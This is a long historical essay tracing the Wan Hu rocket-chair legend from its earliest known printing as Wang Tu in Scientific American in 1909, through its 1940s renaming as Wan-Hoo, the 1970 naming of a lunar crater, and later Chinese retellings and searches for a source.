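# Wan Hu and the rocket chair: the origin and uses of a legend

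## The story and its first known printing in 1909

Wan Hu is the hero of a legend about the first attempt to ride a rocket. In most tellings he is an official of the Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, and he dies in the attempt. Popular books on spaceflight have called him the first astronaut, and a crater on the far side of the Moon is named after him, spelled Wan-Hoo. But nobody has produced a Chinese text from before the twentieth century that mentions him. In the earliest known version, published in an American magazine in October 1909, the hero has a different name and survives.

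In the usual story, a learned official named Wan Hu decided around the year 1500 to fly, by some accounts to the Moon. He set two large kites side by side, fixed a chair to the frame between them, and tied 47 of the biggest rockets he could find to the frame. He sat down and gave the signal, and 47 attendants ran up with torches and lit the fuses. There was a roar, a sheet of flame and a great deal of smoke. When the smoke cleared, Wan Hu and the chair had disappeared.

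The details vary. In some versions, Wan Hu holds a kite in each hand. Chiculture, a Hong Kong website on Chinese culture, dates the flight to the reign of the Yongle emperor in the early fifteenth century. In its version, the machine climbs and covers several hundred metres before it crashes and kills him.

### Rockets and kites in China

By the ninth century Chinese alchemists knew that certain mixtures containing saltpetre and sulphur burned violently, and a military manual of 1044 contains the first known recipes for gunpowder weapons. Rockets came later. A rocket is a tube, closed at one end and packed with black powder (gunpowder made of saltpetre, charcoal and sulphur). The powder has to burn fast enough to drive a jet of gas out of the open end, which pushes the tube the other way, but not so fast that the tube bursts. Historians disagree about when this first worked, but they usually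 propose the twelfth or thirteenth century. The Chinese term for a rocket, *huojian* or "fire arrow", had earlier meant an ordinary arrow with something burning tied to it, so a chronicler's mention of fire arrows is not enough by itself to show that rockets were in use.

By the Ming period, rockets were established weapons, and soldiers fired them in volleys from boxes that held dozens of arrows. Designers also tried stranger weapons, such as the "flying crow bomb", which The World of Chinese describes from a Ming compendium called *Records of Armaments and Military Provisions*. The crow had a body of bamboo, straw and paper, a belly full of gunpowder, and four rockets to carry it. Its crew lit all the fuses at once, but the fuse to the belly was longer than the others, so the crow exploded well into its flight. (In Chiculture's description, the rockets set off the charge when they burn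 out.) This is the closest weapon in the Ming arsenal to Wan Hu's machine, since both had a winged body and several rockets that had to burn together.

Kites are far older. *The Earliest Efforts*, an essay written for the US Centennial of Flight, dates the first Chinese kites to some time in the first millennium BC.

The philosopher Mo Tzu reportedly built a wooden kite in the fifth century BC that broke up after a day of tests, and a general wrote of using a kite for reconnaissance in 206 BC. People also went up on kites, usually against their will. According to an essay from the University of Houston, the sixth-century emperor Kao Yang first threw his enemies off a tower in wings of bamboo matting. When none of them flew, he sent the next group up on large kites, with relatives holding the cables. One prisoner, Yuan Huang-T'ou, landed safely, but the emperor then had him starved to death.

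A rich official in 1500 could have bought rockets and kites, and could have known that a big enough kite will lift a man. The story sounds plausible mostly because of these facts, but they are poor evidence that anyone ever combined rockets and kites, because they would also have made the story easy to invent. An American writer in 1909 who wanted to invent a Chinese aviator would have thought of fireworks and kites first.

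### "The Modern Icarus"

The 1909 version appeared in a Scientific American article called "The Modern Icarus", after the boy in Greek myth who flew too near the sun and fell. The magazine's archive listing, *Stories by John Elfreth Watkins*, dates it 2 October 1909. Flying was much in the news. Louis Blériot had crossed the English Channel in July, and Wilbur Wright had circled the Statue of Liberty three days before the issue date. Two well-known French pilots, Eugène Lefebvre and Ferdinand Ferber, had died in aeroplane accidents in September, which may be why the writer had Icarus in mind.

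Watkins devoted two sentences to Wang Tu, a mandarin (a high Chinese official) of about 2000 BC. "Tradition asserts", Watkins wrote, that Wang Tu was "the first to sacrifice himself to the problem of flying". Wang Tu ordered a pair of large kites, "parallel and horizontal", and sat in a chair between them. Forty-seven attendants with candles lit forty-seven rockets underneath. The rocket under the chair blew up and burned him, and the emperor angrily ordered "a severe paddling for Wang".

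Watkins's version involves less flying than the later story. He never wrote that the chair left the ground, and he did not mention the Moon. A single rocket causes the damage, and nobody vanishes. The word "sacrifice" suggests that Wang Tu died, but he must have lived at least long enough to be paddled as punishment. Still, this is the same tale. Both versions have an official, a chair between two kites, 47 rockets and one attendant for each rocket, which are too many odd details for two people to have invented separately. The rocket books of the 1940s, which renamed him Wan Hu and had him die, must draw on either Watkins or a source that he also used.

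The two kites, parallel and horizontal with a seat between them, fit the description of a biplane, the type that the Wrights flew and that *Scientific American*'s readers knew from photographs. Watkins may only have been choosing words his readers would understand, or somebody may have based the story on a modern aeroplane and given it a Chinese setting. The wording is consistent with either explanation.

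The date of 2000 BC for Wang Tu is impossible. Gunpowder rockets appeared about 3,000 years later, and kites at least a thousand years later. The oldest substantial body of Chinese writing, the oracle bone inscriptions, begins only around 1250 BC, so nobody could have recorded the event when it happened. China also had no emperor in the strict sense until the king of Qin took the title in 221 BC. These objections weaken the story itself less, because a teller could have attached the wrong date to an older tale, and they do not apply to later versions set in the Ming dynasty.

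The date of 2000 BC could come from a garbled memory of Shun, a sage ruler in Chinese legend whom tradition places in the twenty-third century BC. The historian Sima Qian, writing around 100 BC, told how Shun's father set fire to a granary while Shun was on top of it, and Shun jumped to safety holding two broad hats. With its fire, leap and pair of flat surfaces, the story faintly resembles that of Wang Tu. This link is a guess, as Watkins named no source that would confirm it.

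He named no source. His only attribution was "Tradition asserts", and he did not say whose tradition he meant or where he had come across it.

### Was it a joke?

The passage reads like one. It opens solemnly, with talk of sacrifice, and ends with a spanking, and it gives an exact number of rockets but a round number for the date. Watkins followed the story of Wang Tu with other doubtful stories of ancient aviators.

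But it was, and still is, normal to begin a history of flight with a series of such tales. The Centennial of Flight essay mentions Simon the Magician, who supposedly tried to fly before the emperor Nero, in the same few paragraphs as the Chinese kites. A writer could repeat these tales for colour without vouching for them or meaning to fool anyone. Some historians have tried to sort them. Cabinet's *flight chart*, a directory of early attempts, includes some machines that may never have existed alongside others that are beyond doubt, but its compiler also kept a separate checklist of flights to reject as spurious, with reasons. Others dismissed the tales of foolish men and their failed flights, as the American aeronautical scientist Albert Francis Zahm did in *Aërial Navigation* only two years after Watkins.

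Stories about rocket riders appealed to newspapers in those years. *In Search of the First Rocket Man* (Centauri Dreams, 2016), by the science writer Paul Gilster, summarises a 1992 paper on rocket riders by Frank Winter of the National Air and Space Museum in Washington. One of Winter's cases is a "Signor Camarara", whom the Pan-American Exposition at Buffalo advertised in 1901 as a human skyrocket. A newspaper reported that he had already gone up almost 5,000 metres in Peru, on a secret fuel called "dynoascenemite", and had come down by parachute. Winter thought this a hoax, since the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had trouble reaching such heights decades later with much better liquid-fuelled rockets. In 1913 the stuntman Frederick Rodman Law climbed into a gunpowder rocket in Jersey City. It exploded at once and threw him about nine metres, but he escaped with scorched hands and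 face, so he fared much more like Wang Tu than Wan Hu.

American readers, then, were used to this sort of thing, and Watkins probably expected them to smile. The humorous tone doesn't show whether he made Wang Tu up or was passing on a story that had amused him, since he could have joked in either case.

### Father and son

Modern retellings often confuse John Elfreth Watkins, who wrote "The Modern Icarus", with his father of the same name. The Vintage News (2017), for example, credits the article to "a civil engineer who worked on the American railroads", which describes the father. Born in 1852, the elder Watkins worked for the Pennsylvania Railroad, lost his right leg in an accident in 1873, and later became curator of mechanical technology at the United States National Museum, part of the Smithsonian Institution. He died in 1903, six years before the article was published.

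The author was probably the son, John Elfreth Watkins Jr., because *Scientific American* ran a second piece under the same byline, "Testing the Man-Engine", on 4 December 1909. A magazine can print a dead man's work, but two posthumous articles in just over two months, six years after the father's death, would be unusual. The younger Watkins was a journalist, now best known for "What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years", a set of predictions published in the *Ladies' Home Journal* in 1900. He correctly predicted photographs sent by telegraph and shops selling ready-cooked meals, but he also predicted strawberries the size of apples and an alphabet without C, X or Q. He attributed the forecasts to the most learned minds in the country without saying who had made which. The phrase "Tradition asserts" is similarly vague about its source.

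The attribution matters because a curator of technology at the national museum might have had a document in front of him. The popular journalist, a curator's son, might have had one too, but his byline is much weaker evidence that he did.

### What a first printing can show

Historians of words and stories call the earliest surviving text in which a word or story is known to appear its first attestation. This one shows that the tale of the mandarin and his 47 rockets existed by 2 October 1909. It gives no direct information about how much earlier the tale began, which could have been a week or several centuries.

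The earliest known source for a legend can also change when somebody finds an older text. The *Cabinet* directory cites a chronicle of 1516 for its entry on King Bladud, a legendary ruler of Britain who put on wings around 850 BC and fell to his death on a temple of Apollo. Geoffrey of Monmouth had told the same story in the 1130s, almost four centuries before the chronicle but still some two thousand years after the supposed flight.

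Something similar could happen to Wang Tu. According to Centauri Dreams, experts on Chinese science think it more likely that the tale arose in Europe between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, when Chinese themes were in fashion, than that the event happened in China. A first known printing in 1909 is compatible with a European origin but doesn't support it, and nobody has yet put forward a European text that would.

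Ordinary web searches find no printing of the story before 1909. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the searches miss much of what is in scanned newspapers, where a journalist's anecdote is most likely to have appeared first. Finding a column mentioning Wang Tu that the younger Watkins wrote in, say, 1905 would change only the date, but finding the anecdote in a French or English book from 1800 would also show that he did not invent it.

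## How Wang Tu became Wan Hu, and the lunar crater, 1909 to 1970

The next known version of the story, published 35 years after Watkins's, gives the mandarin a new name. It appeared in *Rockets: The Future of Travel Beyond the Stratosphere* (1944) by Willy Ley, a German science writer who had helped to found his country's Society for Space Travel before he emigrated to the United States. According to the entry *Rockets* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Ley called the man Wan-Hoo and treated the tale as a fifteenth-century Chinese legend, in which Wan-Hoo fastens rockets to a chair, straps himself in and takes off into the unknown. The encyclopedia's one-sentence summary doesn't mention kites or the number of rockets, so it is unclear whether those details returned to print with Ley or with later writers.

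Two more books appeared in 1945. German V-2 missiles had been hitting London since the previous September, and American publishers had a ready market for books about rockets. Herbert Zim, who wrote science books for young readers, published *Rockets and Jets*. His Wan-Hoo is an official, a "Chinese gentleman and scholar" who lived "at the turn of the fifteenth century", which could mean 1400 or 1500. The rest of Zim's version, including the order of events, is nearly the story that people tell today. In it, "coolies", as Westerners then called Asian labourers, light the rockets.

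The other book was *The Coming Age of Rocket Power* by George Edward Pendray, a founder of what became the American Rocket Society. He dated the flight to about the year 1500 and called it an "often repeated tale of those early days".

### What stayed and what changed

Writers kept changing the story. A U.S. Naval Institute article on naval rockets (1946) moved Wan-Hoo back to the thirteenth century, and *Jet Propulsion Isn't New!* (Suda, 1949), published in a model-makers' magazine, moved him forward to the end of the sixteenth.

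| | Watkins, 1909 | Zim, 1945 | U.S. Naval Institute, 1946 | Suda, 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | Wang Tu, a mandarin | Wan-Hoo, an official and scholar | Wan-Hoo, a scholar | Wan Hoo, a scholar |
| Date | About 2000 BC | About 1400 or 1500 | Probably about 1232 | 1600 |
| Kites | Two | Two | Several | Two |
| Rockets | 47, under the apparatus | 47, on the frame | A "battery", behind the chair | 47, on the chair |
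| Attendants | 47, with candles | Number not given, with torches | None mentioned | 47 |
| Outcome | Burned, then beaten | Disappears | Vanishes | Unknown |
| Source given | "Tradition asserts" | "if records are correct" | None | None |

All four versions have the chair and the kites, and three have the number 47. That number is the strongest sign of a common origin, because it isn't round and the plot doesn't depend on it.

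The hero of Cyrano de Bergerac's *L'autre monde*, published in 1657, is an independent invention who also rides on fireworks, but he shares none of the details that Watkins's and Zim's accounts have in common. According to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, he straps three rows of rockets to his back and expects each row to light the next as it burns out.

Some of the later copying is easy to see. Suda used Zim's phrase "Chinese gentleman and scholar" word for word. But Suda also wrote that there were 47 coolies, while Zim gave no number, though Watkins did. Suda may have assumed one man per rocket, or he may have worked from a second version as well.

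The dates look like guesses. The U.S. Naval Institute account says Wan-Hoo "probably lived about the time of the 'fire-arrow'", which it had just dated to 1232. The writer seems to have attached the story to the only date he had for early Chinese rockets. Suda gave no year, only "Forty-four years before the conquest by the Manchus". The Manchus took Beijing in 1644, which makes it 1600.

The date could have moved some 3,500 years, from 2000 BC to the Ming dynasty, in the same way. Watkins's date would have seemed less absurd in 1909 than it does now. Ley (1961), in *Ракеты и полеты в космос*, an abridged Soviet translation of a later edition of his book, mentioned many old works stating as fact that the Chinese had rockets by 3000 BC. He did not know where this claim came from and saw no reason to believe it. The rocket historians of the 1940s started from a siege in 1232, so any of them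 who wanted to keep the mandarin had to give him a later date, which they could do without a new source.

Replacing the beating with death is not a great change either. Watkins had already included the explosion and written that Wang Tu was the first "to sacrifice himself". Someone who half remembered the passage could easily have retold it with Wang Tu dying, and so dropped the emperor's punishment. The naval writer kept the joking tone, calling the experiment a perfect success "only in case Wan-Hoo was seeking his ancestors".

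The change of name is harder to explain than the change of date. A writer on rockets had reason to correct an impossible date but not to change the name of an obscure man, so anyone working directly from *Scientific American* would have written Wang Tu. Wan-Hoo looks more like the result of a mishearing, a copying error or a translation. This suggests that at least one version from between 1909 and 1944 is lost, or that Watkins and the rocket writers drew on an older source and spelled the name differently.

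### The missing years

Pendray's phrase "often repeated" also suggests that there were versions from those years, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A writer without a source may well call a tale often repeated, and Ley's book had come out only the year before. Pendray may also have meant that people told the story aloud. He had visited Ley's rocket society in Berlin in 1931, so the story could have crossed the Atlantic in conversation, in either direction.

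A few web searches in English and Russian turn up no version of the story from 1910 to 1943. German books and magazines are more promising, since Ley was writing in Berlin during the rocket craze of the late 1920s. A German "Wan-Hu" from that time would help explain the change of name.

Zim's "if records are correct" has probably misled more people than Pendray's phrase. A reader would naturally suppose that there were Chinese records and that Zim, or somebody he trusted, had seen them, but Zim cited none. Watkins had claimed only that there was a tradition.

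### The Civil Air Patrol picture

The best-known picture of Wan Hu comes from the United States Civil Air Patrol, a volunteer auxiliary of the US Air Force that also teaches young people about aviation. It shows him launching his chair, with made-up characters that resemble Chinese writing. An artist copying a Chinese original would hardly have needed to invent characters, so the drawing is not evidence of an older Chinese picture or text.

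By March 2001, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama had a page about Wan Hoo and his "space vehicle" on its rocket history site. *The Space Age Turns 50*, a course page from East Tennessee State University, credits its picture to the Marshall site and concludes that riding rockets is "risky and potentially deadly". The US military's image service also has a copy of the picture, NASA's *Legend of Wan Hoo* (2013), and gives the "date taken" as 20 November 2009, which is almost certainly not when it was drawn.

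Unlike the versions of the 1940s, the caption to this copy describes a large wicker chair without kites, and Wan Hoo is trying to reach the Moon. None of the four versions in the table mentions the Moon. Somebody added it later, perhaps once real rockets were heading there, and it suits a hero who vanishes better than one who is paddled. Another NASA history of rockets, from the Glenn Research Center in Ohio, keeps the two kites along with the 47 rockets and 47 assistants.

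Both NASA texts present the story as a legend, so the agency has not vouched for the flight. But the Glenn text calls it an old Chinese legend, and the caption calls it "one ancient legend". A more useful caution would be that the legend itself may be no older than the aeroplane and may not be Chinese. Readers would not suspect this, whereas few need warning that a man may not have flown to the Moon on fireworks around 1500.

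### The crater

Wan-Hoo is a crater about 52 kilometres across, at 9.8° south and 138.8° west on the far side of the Moon. It lies south-west of Hertzsprung, a huge impact basin, and debris from that impact has spilled over Wan-Hoo's walls. The crater can't be seen from Earth because the Moon always keeps nearly the same face towards us. The far side was unknown until the Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed it in 1959. Within a decade, Soviet and American spacecraft had mapped hundreds of unnamed craters there.

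The International Astronomical Union (IAU) was responsible for naming them. It set up a small working group under the American astronomer Donald Menzel, with Marcel Minnaert of the Netherlands, Audouin Dollfus of France and a Soviet member, at first A. A. Mikhailov and from 1969 B. Levin. According to the IAU, the group met four times in 1968 and 1969, in Massachusetts, Paris, Moscow and Meudon. It followed the union's 1961 rules, under which craters were normally named after dead astronomers or other scientists.

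Menzel presented the result on 20 August 1970 at the University of Sussex, near Brighton. The minutes are in the IAU's *Proceedings of the Fourteenth General Assembly* (1971). Members received lists of names with biographies and coordinates, and accompanying maps. The list included twelve living people as an exception: six Soviet cosmonauts and six American astronauts.

The objections were practical. A member named Arthur complained that the explorer Sven Hedin now had a crater on the far side, although British observers had for years used the name Hedin for one on the near side. He also disliked having one named crater inside another, as with Krylov and Ingalls inside Korolev, because it would confuse the lettering of smaller craters nearby. Another member wanted a second Russell honoured as well as the astronomer H. N. Russell. Menzel moved eight of the names and came back a few days later,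 and the members approved the revised list unanimously by voice vote. The General Assembly then accepted "approximately 500 names" in a single resolution.

Nobody in the minutes asked whether Wan-Hoo had existed, and they had no particular reason to, since the working group had not claimed that he did. The published list, Bell, Dollfus and colleagues (1971), in *Report on lunar nomenclature*, came with short biographical notes. The Moon's *Wan-Hoo*, a page in an online lunar encyclopedia, quotes the one for this crater. The note begins "according to legend" and describes how Wan-Hoo built a rocket from a seat, 47 solid-propellant rockets and "2 box-like kites", and "perished in trying to take off". The kites have changed again in this version. The Australian engineer Lawrence Hargrave invented the box kite in 1893, so whoever wrote the note was either embroidering or had a modern picture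 in mind.

A crater's name shows only that a committee in a given year knew of somebody and thought the name suitable. For Wan-Hoo that year was 1970, a quarter of a century after Zim and Pendray. People still treat the crater as proof that he existed. This is understandable, since many craters honour real scientists, philosophers, mathematicians and explorers, as Smithsonian magazine's *How Are Places On The Moon Named?* explains. But plenty of others have mythical namesakes. Daedalus and Icarus received far-side craters in 1970, the same year as Willy Ley, a real person who had died the year before. In 2019 the union approved the name Zhinyu for a crater less than four kilometres wide. Its namesake, according to the US Geological Survey's gazetteer entry *Zhinyu*, is a fairy in the Chinese folk tale of the cowherd and the weaver girl.

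When China's first lunar orbiter sent back an image of the crater, Wood (2007) wrote in *Wahoo for Wan-Hoo* that the crater exists but that there was no evidence "that Wan-Hoo ever existed".

The union decided on the name, although some writers, including Walter Sierra in *Beyond the Saga of Rocket Science* (2016), credit NASA. The mistake may have begun because NASA paid for some of the work. Its library record for the 1971 list includes a grant number, and Menzel, in *Development of Lunar Nomenclature*, reported to NASA on later naming work under another grant.

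The minutes do not record who proposed Wan-Hoo, but a former spelling gives a small clue to how the name had travelled. *The Moon* also lists Van-Gu, which the union used at some point and which looks like Russian put back into Latin letters. Russian writers often turn a foreign *h* into a *g*, so that Hitler becomes Gitler, but their standard system for Chinese words turns *hu* into *khu*. A Russian who wrote Van-Gu had probably found the name in a Western book, not a Chinese one.

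## The story in China and the search for a Chinese source

Chinese writers seem to have taken Wan Hu from a Western book too. In June 2012, as China prepared to launch its first woman astronaut, the Beijing Evening News (2012) printed *中国古代的"航天员"* ("Ancient China's 'Astronauts'"), a survey of legendary and historical fliers. The article cites old Chinese texts for most of the stories, such as the official histories of the Han and Song dynasties, but for Wan Hu it cites only Herbert Zim's 1945 American book *Rockets and Jets*. Someone writing a patriotic article would surely have preferred a Ming source if he had known of one.

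The passage he gave as Zim's differs slightly from what Zim wrote. In the Chinese version, Wan Hu fixes 47 rockets behind a chair, ties himself to its front and holds a large kite in each hand. He expects the rockets' push and the kites' lift to carry him forward. In Zim's version, the kites and rockets were on a frame. The date, "about the end of the fourteenth century", could still be Zim's, if his "turn of the fifteenth century" meant 1400. Chinese writers probably knew Zim through a loose translation or through another book that had retold his story.

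That other book may have been Russian. The Beijing Evening News reports that Soviet, German and British rocket experts also told the story, and quotes an unnamed Soviet expert who praised the Chinese as the first to dream of sending a man up by solid-fuel rocket. In the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (July 2021), Wan Hu sits in a "snake-shaped flying car", though none of the American versions of the 1940s has a snake. The Russian for a kite is *vozdushny zmei*, literally "air serpent", and *zmei* alone can mean either. A translator working from a Soviet book could easily have turned the kites into a snake. This is a guess, though China did translate a great many Soviet technical and popular science books in the 1950s.

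It is unclear when the story first appeared in Chinese. A few web searches found no dated Chinese version from before the 2012 article, but the story must have appeared decades earlier, because the article mentions that others had already elaborated it and given Wan Hu a career. The best places to look for an earlier version are the books of Liu Xianzhou, a historian of Chinese engineering, and Pan Jixing, a historian of early Chinese rockets.

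The first instalment of a 1978 magazine history of rockets doesn't mention Wan Hu or a rocket chair, where he might be expected. The instalment, published in a US Air Force translation as *The History of the Development and Use of Rockets* (Ling, 1980), begins with the moon goddess Chang'e and tales of flying people and wooden birds. It then covers Ming weapons that used several rockets together and goes as far as Leonardo da Vinci. The history continued in a later instalment, so Ling may have planned to include Wan Hu when he reached human spaceflight.

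The translation also dates the first rockets to "about 1000 B.C.", but Ling's preface describes about a thousand years of rocket development, so he must have meant AD 1000. Watkins's date of 2000 BC for Wang Tu could have come from a similar slip.

### Households or tigers

A translator who found "Wan-Hoo" in an English book had to choose Chinese characters for it. The English spelling doesn't show the tones, so several pairs of characters would fit, and Chinese writers have used two. 万户 means "ten thousand households" and was a military rank, wanhu, under the Mongol Yuan dynasty, which ruled China before the Ming. 万虎 means "ten thousand tigers" or, because Wan is also a surname, a man named Tiger Wan. The Beijing Evening News gives both, and its writer thought more study was needed to establish whether Wan Hu was a name or an office.

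The characters 万户, "ten thousand households", are the obvious way to write "Wan Hu" in Chinese, because educated Chinese readers know them as a historical rank and the hero of the story is an official. The match between his name and a real rank is therefore weak evidence that he held it. If a translator chose the characters to fit the English spelling, the rank may have entered the story through that choice.

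Deriving the hero's name from the rank also doesn't fit the 1909 version well, because the hero there is called Wang Tu, the earliest known name. If Wan-Hoo were the earliest form, somebody could have heard a Chinese story about "a wanhu" and mistaken the rank for a name. But since Wang Tu appears first, anyone who derives the hero from the rank has to suppose that Watkins, or whoever told him the story, garbled the name and that Ley's source had it right.

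### Five endings

Once the story was in Chinese, writers added details that Zim had left out. They gave Wan Hu a backstory, and in most of their versions he leaves the ground.

The Chinese text that the Beijing Evening News credits to Zim calls Wan Hu an official, and the newspaper adds that he fell to his death soon after take-off. It also reports that later writers gave him a résumé, in which he trained as a carpenter and worked in an arms factory. In *人类的航天鼻祖* ("The Ancestor of Human Spaceflight"), an undated page from the Qian Xuesen Library in Shanghai, he is sick of office and human society and decides to live on the Moon. He climbs a high mountain on a moonlit night, points himself at the Moon and lights the fuse. People later find his body and the wreckage at the foot of a distant mountain.

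| Telling | Date | Who he was | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Evening News, citing Zim | End of the fourteenth century | An official | Took off, fell and died |
| Beijing Evening News, citing the engineer Wang Shizhuo | 1483 | A rich man's son who refused to seek office | Not given |
| Xinmin Weekly, December 2020 | Late fourteenth century | A scholar and weapon-maker | Died when the rockets exploded |
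| Chiculture | Early fifteenth century | Not given | Flew several hundred metres, crashed and died |
| Qian Xuesen Library | Ming dynasty | A disillusioned official | Shot into the air; body found later |

The figure of several hundred metres may come from the range of a weapon. Ling gave a range of over 300 metres for the flying crow bomb (a "duck" in the translation), and a writer estimating how far Wan Hu could have gone might well have borrowed the range of the most comparable machine.

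Science and Technology Daily's *The Man Ignited the Dream to Space* (2022) says that the date is uncertain, with many accounts placing Wan Hu in the sixteenth century, but that most sources agree on how he flew. A Chinese record ought to settle who he was, when he lived and how he died. Chinese writers disagree on these points but agree on the chair, the kites and the 47 rockets, all of which Watkins had printed in America by 1909. This is a strange pattern for a historical event, and it looks as if the Chinese writers were adding to an American story.

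### Looking for him in the records

Joseph Needham, the British biochemist who became the leading Western historian of Chinese science, doubted the story in the gunpowder volume of *Science and Civilisation in China* (1987), which he wrote with Ho Ping-Yü, Lu Gwei-Djen and Wang Ling. He found no firm historical reference to Wan Hu, so he thought somebody might have invented the tale during or after the period of chinoiserie, the European fashion for Chinese and imitation Chinese themes. Needham was not looking for Wan Hu in particular, but his opinion carries weight because he and his colleagues had spent decades reading Chinese texts on gunpowder, where a rocket chair would be most likely to turn up. His "or after" allows for the possibility that an American journalist invented the tale in 1909.

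Frank Winter searched for Wan Hu for his 1992 paper on rocket riders. According to Centauri Dreams, he checked biographical guides and histories of the Ming dynasty and found no mention of Wan Hu.

Both men relied on an argument from silence, the inference that something did not happen because sources that should mention it do not. This argument is only as strong as the reasons for expecting a mention. The Ming state employed many thousands of officials at any one time, and most of them left no biography. A provincial magistrate's death in an explosion in his garden could have gone unrecorded, or it could be mentioned in a local history that no one has searched for him. Winter also searched by name, so if "Wan Hu" is a rank or a bad transcription, he could have read about the right man under another name without recognizing him.

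Chinese historians did record attempts at flight and new methods for making fire arrows. The Beijing Evening News retells a case from the *History of the Han*, when the emperor Wang Mang was recruiting men with special skills to fight the nomads on his northern border. One man said he could fly a thousand *li* (several hundred kilometres) in a day and spy on the enemy. He tied on two wings made from the feathers of large birds, flew a few hundred paces and came down. Wang Mang thought the skill useless but gave him a post. The *History of the Song* records that in 970 Feng Jisheng, a mere clerk in the war ministry, presented a method for making fire arrows to the first Song emperor, who rewarded him with clothes and silk.

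Both of these men performed for an emperor, which is probably how they got into the histories. Wan Hu usually does his experiment at home, but in the 1909 version the emperor must have heard about it, because he is angry enough to have Wan Hu beaten.

So the lack of a Chinese source is fairly weak evidence against the existence of an obscure man who tried something foolish around 1500. It would be much stronger evidence against the man some Chinese writers now describe, a senior officer who had armed the founder of the dynasty, because Ming historians took great interest in the founder's followers.

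### Tao Chengdao of Jinhua

In the version of the story that Xinmin Weekly told in December 2020, Wan Hu was born Tao Guangyi and lived at the end of the Yuan dynasty and the beginning of the Ming. He became head of the Tao family academy at Wuzhou, now Jinhua, in the eastern province of Zhejiang, and changed his name to Tao Chengdao. He dabbled in alchemy until an accident turned him to firearms. When the rebel leader Zhu Yuanzhang took Wuzhou, Tao joined him with his students and offered him the weapons he had made. They won battles, and Zhu, who later became the first Ming emperor, rewarded Tao with the rank of wanhu. In old age Tao tied 47 home-made rockets to a chair, took a kite in each hand and had someone light the fuses. The rockets exploded and killed him.

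Some accounts, including an illustrated physics primer by Shu Xili published in Taiwan in 2020, add that he died in 1390. The earliest dated texts about Tao that a web search easily turns up are also from 2020, though older ones may well exist. A 2012 passage on Wan Hu in the Beijing Evening News did not mention Tao. Xinmin Weekly cites no source for Tao's life.

The date of 1390 also fits suspiciously well with the phrase "about the end of the fourteenth century" in Chinese writers' translation of Zim. Anyone who used that translation to search for a real person behind the story would have looked in the first decades of the Ming, rather than around 1500, where someone who had read only Pendray would have looked.

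### Was there still such a rank?

A wanhu, literally "ten thousand households", was a senior officer. The Yuan graded wanhu commands by whether they had more than 3,000, 5,000 or 7,000 soldiers. According to the historian Yu Chih-chia's *虛實參半的先祖歷史* ("A Half-True Ancestral History", 2015), when the Yuan began shipping grain by sea in 1282, it also gave the title to two former pirates and a military officer, whom it put in charge of three new transport commands.

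Zhu Yuanzhang's generals at first used the old Yuan titles, including *wanhu*. According to the official *History of Ming*, he abolished these titles when he became Prince of Wu in 1364 and graded his officers by the number of men they actually led. An officer with 5,000 soldiers became a *zhihui*, or commander, one with 1,000 a *qianhu* ("thousand households"), and one with 100 a *baihu* ("hundred households"). No rank above the *qianhu* was still named for a number of households. The change soon reached the provinces. A local history that Yu quotes records that Chaling, in Hunan, had a *wanhu* office under the Yuan and a Ming-style guard from 1367.

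Zhu took Wuzhou in the winter of 1358–59, so Tao could have received the rank in the five years after that. Xinmin Weekly's 2021 article says Zhu granted it as emperor, but the Ming dynasty began only in 1368, after the rank had been abolished. The 2020 article describes Zhu as already Prince of Wu when he took Wuzhou, which also puts Tao's promotion after the abolition. These may be a magazine's mistakes about a true story, since the 2020 article also dates the naming of the lunar crater to 16 July 1969, the day Apollo 11 took off, about a year too early. But a writer with a document about Tao's promotion would have been less likely to misdate the promotion.

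A simpler problem is that Chinese speakers normally put a surname before a rank. People would have called this man Tao Wanhu, and a foreigner who heard about him should have repeated the surname too.

### What a family history would be worth

The change of name, the family academy and the service under Zhu are details one would expect in a genealogy, the record that many Chinese families kept of their ancestors and reprinted every few generations. If the Tao family of Jinhua has one that mentions the rockets, it would be the most important document on the legend, though it would need to be treated with caution as evidence.

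Yu, who works at Academia Sinica in Taipei, has studied Ming military families for decades and found many forgeries in their genealogies. Her 2015 study is about the Xu family of Yiyang in Hunan. Their founding ancestor, Xu Mingfu, supposedly wrote memoirs at 60, 70 and 80, which describe him as an officer in charge of grain ships and a nephew of Xu Da, one of Zhu's greatest generals. One branch of the family believed this, but another pointed out that the text behind it had surfaced only in 1729, when a wandering relative brought it home.

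Yu checked the offices in the memoirs against the institutions of the time. In them, Mingfu joins the Changsha guard in 1370, but the guard did not have that name until 1372. Officers on the grain boats were not called *qianzong* until the Qing dynasty, which followed the Ming. No combination of real Ming titles produces the honorary title he claimed. Yu concluded that his career was not credible.

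But she did not dismiss the memoirs, in which somebody had added a grand career to the history of a real family. They date one event to the thirty-sixth year of the Hongwu reign, which ended in its thirty-first, and she thought an ordinary forger under the Qing was unlikely to have invented this date. The account of how Mingfu passed the family's military service on to an adopted son agrees with other records of conscription in Hunan, and she considered it the most reliable part.

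Tao Chengdao could be a similar case. A schoolmaster of that name may have lived in Jinhua and even made weapons for Zhu, and a descendant or a local enthusiast could have added the rockets six centuries later. The date of any Tao genealogy that contains the story therefore matters most. The seven Xu genealogies that Yu compared were printed between 1923 and 1947, and a family preparing a new edition could add whatever it had recently learned. A rocket chair in a Tao genealogy from 1930 could be a recent addition of this kind, but one in an edition from 1830 would overturn most of what people now believe about the origin of the story.

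### The Qian Xuesen anecdote

Believers in Tao also appeal to Qian Xuesen, the engineer who founded China's missile and space programme after he returned from the United States in 1955. In Xinmin Weekly's version, Qian told some young people that his teacher Wang Shizhuo had told him the story of Tao Chengdao, who was buried among the flowers on Wanjia Mountain. In the same account, an American rocket expert called James MacDonald praises Wan Hu as a "young rocket expert", although a few lines earlier the magazine describes Tao making his flight in old age.

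In an earlier and quite different version in the Beijing Evening News, Wang told Qian about a man named Wan Hu, written with the character for "tiger", who flew in 1483. He came from a rich family and was well read, but did not sit the civil service examinations because he preferred science to office. This man was born long after Tao's death and could not have received anything from Zhu Yuanzhang. Someone seems to have kept the famous teacher and pupil and replaced the hero. Even the 2012 version came out three years after Qian's death, too late for him to correct it. The Qian Xuesen Library, which commemorates him, tells the story of Wan Hu without mentioning that Qian ever told it.

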